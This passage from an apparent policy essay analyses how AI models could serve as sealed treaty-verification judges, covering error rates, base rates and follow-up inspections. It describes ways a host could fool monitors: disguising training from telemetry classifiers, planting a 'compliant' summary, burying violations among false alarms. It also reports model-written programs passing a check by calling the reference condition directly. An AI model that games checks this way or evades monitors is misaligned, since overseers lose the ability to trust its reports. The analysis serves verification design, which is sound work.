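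Each side might also bias its own model. If B is inspecting A and a guilty finding requires both models to flag A, A could veto it with a model that always clears A. If one flag is enough, B could accuse A at will with a model that always flags A.

The treaty could avoid both outcomes by sending disagreements to human inspectors. If the judges make mistakes independently at the rates above, both would flag a guilty host 81% of the time, disagree 18% of the time and both clear it 1% of the time. They would disagree about an innocent host 3.9% of the time. A biased model could force more human inspections, but it could not decide a case by itself. A sudden rise in disagreements would give both governments a reason to examine the models.

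If the models' mistakes were independent, adding a third model and following the majority would lower the miss rate to 2.8% and the false alarm rate to 0.12%. But if A's model always cleared A and B's model always flagged A, the third model would decide every case. The error rates would return to 10% and 2%, and A and B would again need to agree on a single model.

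## How well current language models audit code and training logs

In the last examples, we assumed that a judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent hosts. Before A and B rely on a real model, they need to measure both rates, because a judge can bring either one to zero by giving every host the same answer. A judge that always answers "not compliant", for example, never misses a violation but flags every innocent host.

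### Finding flaws in real software

Current models can find serious faults in very large programs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting about independent checks on AI development, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Programmers have studied much of that software for years, so a similar model could probably find things in A's code that a human inspector would miss.

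The figure counts only the flaws Mythos found, not the ones it missed or the reports it got wrong. Finding thousands of flaws across the world's software is also different from finding the single violation in one host's files.

False reports are also easier to identify in security work. If a model reports that a very long password will crash a program, an engineer can enter one and see whether it does. No such test would show why A put virology papers in its training data.

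The way a model is asked to check code can matter as much as the choice of model. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs when they reviewed the code, but found them when engineers asked for a mathematical proof that the code was correct. For instance, a reviewer can overlook that a line dividing a payment by the number of recipients fails when there are no recipients. Attempting a proof exposes this bug because the proof has to cover every case.

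This is one company's experience from May 2026, and no hit rate was reported. But it suggests giving a sealed judge narrow claims to prove where possible. "Every file this program loads is on A's declared list" is a better task than "look for anything suspicious", though proving it wouldn't explain why A chose those files.

### How far to trust a verdict that two readings share

One way to check a judge is to run it again or compare it with another model. *FCP* (2026), a November paper on checking what language models write, found that agreement can be poor evidence of correctness. Thirty programs agreed with their own tests and still had errors. In eight tasks, programs from three different models gave misleading agreement, with the same results on every call. The usual reason is a shared misreading. If a requirement says "within a month" and both the program and its tests use 30 days, they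 will match even if whoever wrote the requirement meant a calendar month.

In the same experiments, a language-model judge approved every answer to a prompt that no answer could satisfy. This was one prompt, so the result doesn't give an error rate. But the same mistake would be dangerous when checking a treaty, because a judge that approves everything it reads will appear accurate as long as every host complies.

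Disagreement was much more informative. In all 45 cases where two models wrote different formal requirements for the same hardware, there was a real error. This supports sending disagreements between two treaty judges to human inspectors. But hardware requirements are fairly precise, and two judges may disagree about a treaty question without either being wrong, because the wording allows both answers.

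A single model can also produce inconsistent versions of the same criteria. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) gave small models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 96 documents about clinical trials. One model translated a trial's criteria into an exact logical condition, and either the same model or a different one wrote a program meant to apply them. Software called Dafny then checked the program against the condition. When the same model did both jobs from identical text, the program and the condition agreed only 59.3% of the time.

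That figure probably overstates how often a yes-or-no verdict would change. For example, one reading of "no recent heart attack" might exclude patients who had one in the past six months and another those who had one in the past year, but both readings give the same answer for nearly every patient. The models were also small and well behind the best available in November 2026. Even so, the result fits Rowstron's experience with a much stronger model, whose answers to questions about code alone changed in 18 of 63 cases.

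Maji also found that some of the weaker model's programs passed the check by cheating. They called the other model's condition directly instead of working out the criteria themselves. Removing these cases cut that pair's agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%. A treaty would need to guard against a similar shortcut. If A's files contained a summary that described the run as compliant, the judge might repeat it instead of reading the training data.

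Having a judge read the same case several times helps when its mistakes are random. If it gets a case wrong 10% of the time and each reading is independent, the majority verdict of five readings will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the judge misunderstands the rule, all five readings will probably be wrong.

### Small samples and one-sided scores

Rowstron's judge recognised all 21 mismatched papers. The 3/n rule of thumb, used earlier for random proofs, puts an upper limit of about 14% on its true miss rate, so it could still miss one violation in eight.

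Measuring false alarm rates requires much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that a judge flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent hosts, A and B would need about 3,000 compliant cases with no false alarms. Public cases may have been in the model's training data, so A and B would have to write many new ones.

The best tool in AuditBench had a 58% success rate at finding hidden traits, but it was allowed ten guesses per attempt, so even a successful attempt could include nine wrong guesses. That is useful to a researcher who can follow up each guess. But countries would soon stop using a treaty judge if nine of its ten accusations were false.

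### Recognising work from hardware readings

A language model can also inspect readings from the machines without looking at the code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (June 2025) proposed that software collect figures such as power use, the number of chips and the total number of clock cycles, and that a language model review them along with low-level logs. The model would run on the host's premises, which would give the host some assurance that its data wasn't leaving the site.

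The reasoning is that a false story is hard to keep consistent across several kinds of data. If A says that 500 chips were answering customers, but the power readings match training and the logs list 800 chips, the model might notice the contradiction. At the time, researchers still had to collect examples of compliant and non-compliant work before they could measure how reliable this check was.

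Hausenloy and Li's language-model inspector, which classifies workloads from hardware readings, is the closest thing to a demonstration of a treaty judge. Such classification is useful because each party to an agreement needs to know whether chips the other declares as used to serve customers are really training a model. But their work doesn't show whether a model can read millions of lines of logs and code, spot a forged record or decide what a training run was for.

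Better classification wouldn't close that gap, because the readings don't show what a model is being asked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators could match their chips' activity to a list of approved patterns, such as a particular version of Llama 3 answering questions on 128 H100 chips. The same model would produce a very similar pattern whether the questions were about sport or cybersecurity. This protects the host's privacy, but it also means inspectors couldn't use the pattern to enforce a rule about content.

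There are better measurements for specialised classifiers, which are smaller programs trained for this one task. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested a classifier that uses readings chips already report, on nine models of graphics chip. It correctly labelled 98.2% of workloads as training or not training. The researchers then ran a five-round contest between the classifier and an evader, with 20 families of tricks for disguising training. Accuracy in the adversarial tests was between 43% and 87%.

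The defender can recover some of this loss, as Gargiulo and Kulp did by adding a test for dips in current. But evaders can then look for ways around each new defence, so a single accuracy figure mostly reflects the particular defences and evasions the researchers tested.

A detector can misjudge unfamiliar work even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector trained only on examples of Llama models being trained. It recognised the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, and clearly separated both from an image-recognition model. BERT, an older kind of language model, landed near the boundary. Whether such work counts as normal depends on where the threshold is set, so the detector could flag an honest host's unusual project.

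### Why a treaty judge may do worse than its test scores

Most tests don't include anyone trying to fool the model, whereas a treaty judge would face a government that could prepare for months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a determined cheat could keep adjusting forbidden work until the classifier accepted it.

The judge may also have to be smaller than the best models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, existing protected hardware is generally impractical for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. Rowstron's workaround of using a remote model would not be acceptable for state secrets. So results from a leading company's newest model may be a poor guide to how well the model in the sealed room would perform.

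A sealed judge would have no internet connection, so it could not look up the documentation for an unfamiliar software library, as a coding assistant can. It would have only what the two sides had loaded beforehand. They could include a large collection of technical references, but it would not cover a tool that A's engineers wrote last month and never documented.

The judge would also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection procedures in the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If A and B take 18 months to negotiate, test and approve a judge, it could be a generation behind the models whose training it has to inspect. Its replacement would need new tests, because a model with a better average score could still miss problems the old one caught.

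The need for a model that both sides accept may also rule out the strongest auditor. Participants at the May 2026 workshop, attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers, still listed how AI models could analyse confidential material at scale without losing security or accuracy as an open question.

### What happens when violations are rare

Even a very accurate judge will produce mostly false alarms if nearly everyone complies. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 audits (0.1%) involve a violation. If it detects 95% of violations, it will correctly flag about 9.5 cases on average. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 compliant cases, it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

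In general, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of audits with a violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps p at 0.1% and changes the other two.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
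| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would let B trust a flag much more, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would hardly help. B might even prefer a judge that catches only 60% of violations if it rarely raises false alarms. This is awkward for developers who compete to find the most bugs, because a model tuned to report every possible problem would make a poor treaty judge.

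A "compliant" verdict is much more reliable than a flag. Of the roughly 9,890 cases that the judge clears, an average of 0.5 are violations, or about one in 20,000. Before the audit, B would have put the chance at one in 1,000. How reliable a verdict is also depends on p. If B has good reason to think that 5% of the audits involve violations, it can expect 475 true flags and 95 false ones, so five out of six flags would be right.

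Ten thousand audits is a lot for human inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A computer could do far more, but this makes false alarms harder to handle. A judge that checked a million samples a day with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

### Hiding among the false alarms

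False alarms also give A a way to cheat without evading the judge. After investigating 90 innocent flags in a row, B's inspectors may stop trusting the judge and dismiss the next flag. A can exploit this by keeping its violations close enough to ordinary mistakes that they look like another false alarm.

Cankaya's argument for deterrence depends on this point. In the earlier example, any chance of exposure above 10% was enough to deter A from cheating. Suppose the judge flags 95% of violations, but B seriously pursues only one flag in 20. A's chance of exposure is then 4.75%, so A gains by cheating.

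A could also raise the false alarm rate on purpose by writing its permitted code in a way that confuses the judge. If the rate rose from 1% to 5%, the 9.5 true flags would be mixed in with about 500 false ones. And once inspectors have found an innocent explanation for one kind of flag, A could use that explanation to hide violations. For example, if the judge keeps flagging a file format that A's medical researchers use, and the two sides agree to ignore those flags, A could then store weapons papers in that format.

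#### Sampling the same work repeatedly

The usual reply is that a long violation gives the judge many chances to detect it. A guilty site should be flagged much more often than an innocent one, which will still be flagged occasionally.

Suppose B samples 100 records from each site, and the judge has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate for each record. The judge will flag about one record at a compliant site, and about ten at a guilty site where a tenth of the records contain a violation. If B investigates only sites with at least six flags, it will catch about 95% of the guilty sites and investigate about 0.05% of the compliant ones. If 10 out of 10,000 sites are guilty, B will investigate an average of between nine and ten guilty sites and about five compliant ones.

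The same reasoning could apply to a whole facility's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) compares two explanations of the readings: the site is running its declared work, or the operator has replaced some of it with a training run. One reading may not be enough to tell which is right, because the meter records only an average over a period. But a training run that lasts weeks would produce many readings, so B could keep testing while there was still time to respond.

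The calculation for the 100 records assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge misreads one of A's standard file formats, it may flag 60 of 100 compliant records. Checking many records would then make B more confident in a false accusation. Checking many records also does little to catch a short violation, such as an afternoon spent fine-tuning a finished model, because the violation may produce only one or two records.

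#### Following up in stages

B can also respond to a flag without making an accusation. Suppose B sends each of the 109 flags from the 10,000 audits to a second, more thorough check that confirms 90% of true violations and clears 90% of innocent hosts. About 8.6 true flags and 10 false ones remain for human inspectors to investigate, so almost half of their cases are real violations. The second check also lowers overall detection from 95% to about 86%.

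The second check has to examine new evidence, or it may repeat the original mistake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could read a model's code and watch it run on harmless data while the host withholds the sensitive data. That could explain an unusual hardware reading. A flag about the sensitive data itself is harder to check, and disclosure would have to happen in stages that limit how much B sees each time.

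The judge would be only one of several sources of evidence. Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations or chips. If the judge flags a run in the same week that an employee reports it and the power readings don't match A's declaration, B has much better grounds to act than if it had three flags from the same judge.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unexplained computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. States have often been reluctant to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally, and an automatic rule would spare them from making the accusation. It would also prevent inspectors from quietly dismissing flags. But with a 1% false alarm rate, the rule would send inspectors to many innocent sites.

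To make it harder for A to hide violations among the flags that inspectors ignore, B could fully investigate a small random share of those flags. If the inspectors checked 5% of the flags from the medical file format, they would have about a 40% chance of catching A after ten flagged violations. B could also investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, which is the only way to find out, once the treaty is in force, how many violations the judge is missing.

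### How much doubt the test-ban negotiators would accept

No error rate will satisfy everyone, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Earthquakes could therefore cause false alarms, and on-site inspections were the way to follow up on suspicious signals.

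Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. More inspections would have resolved more of the doubtful tremors but given foreign inspectors more opportunities to spy, and each government chose its number based on the balance it could accept, not on the science. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

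The earlier example also shows how a quota on visits would affect the AI judge. Suppose B has the 109 flags and no way to rank them. With three visits, it has about a one-in-four chance of reaching a site with a real violation. With seven, the chance is a little under half. Whether a one-in-four chance is enough is a judgment for governments rather than engineers.

Opponents of the test ban also exploited scientific uncertainty. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker tremor, so they argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity and hide the work. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. A critic of an AI treaty could similarly argue that countries could cheat because one planted comment had fooled an AI judge in a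 laboratory.

Daley argues that better AI could make this problem worse. A stronger model can detect more cheating, but it can also infer more about the host from the same data, so the host may restrict access. B then has more doubt, and B's domestic critics demand stricter checks, which require even more access. Better AI also helps the party that is cheating. A better judge therefore doesn't automatically make an agreement more likely.

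To slow this cycle, Daley wants both sides to test verification systems together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree in advance on what the attackers may do, publish who paid for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. A jointly trusted panel could keep the attack methods secret and release the results with their margins of error. An international group of scientists spent two decades on this kind of work before many of the group's ideas became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI models change too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that the two sides can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.
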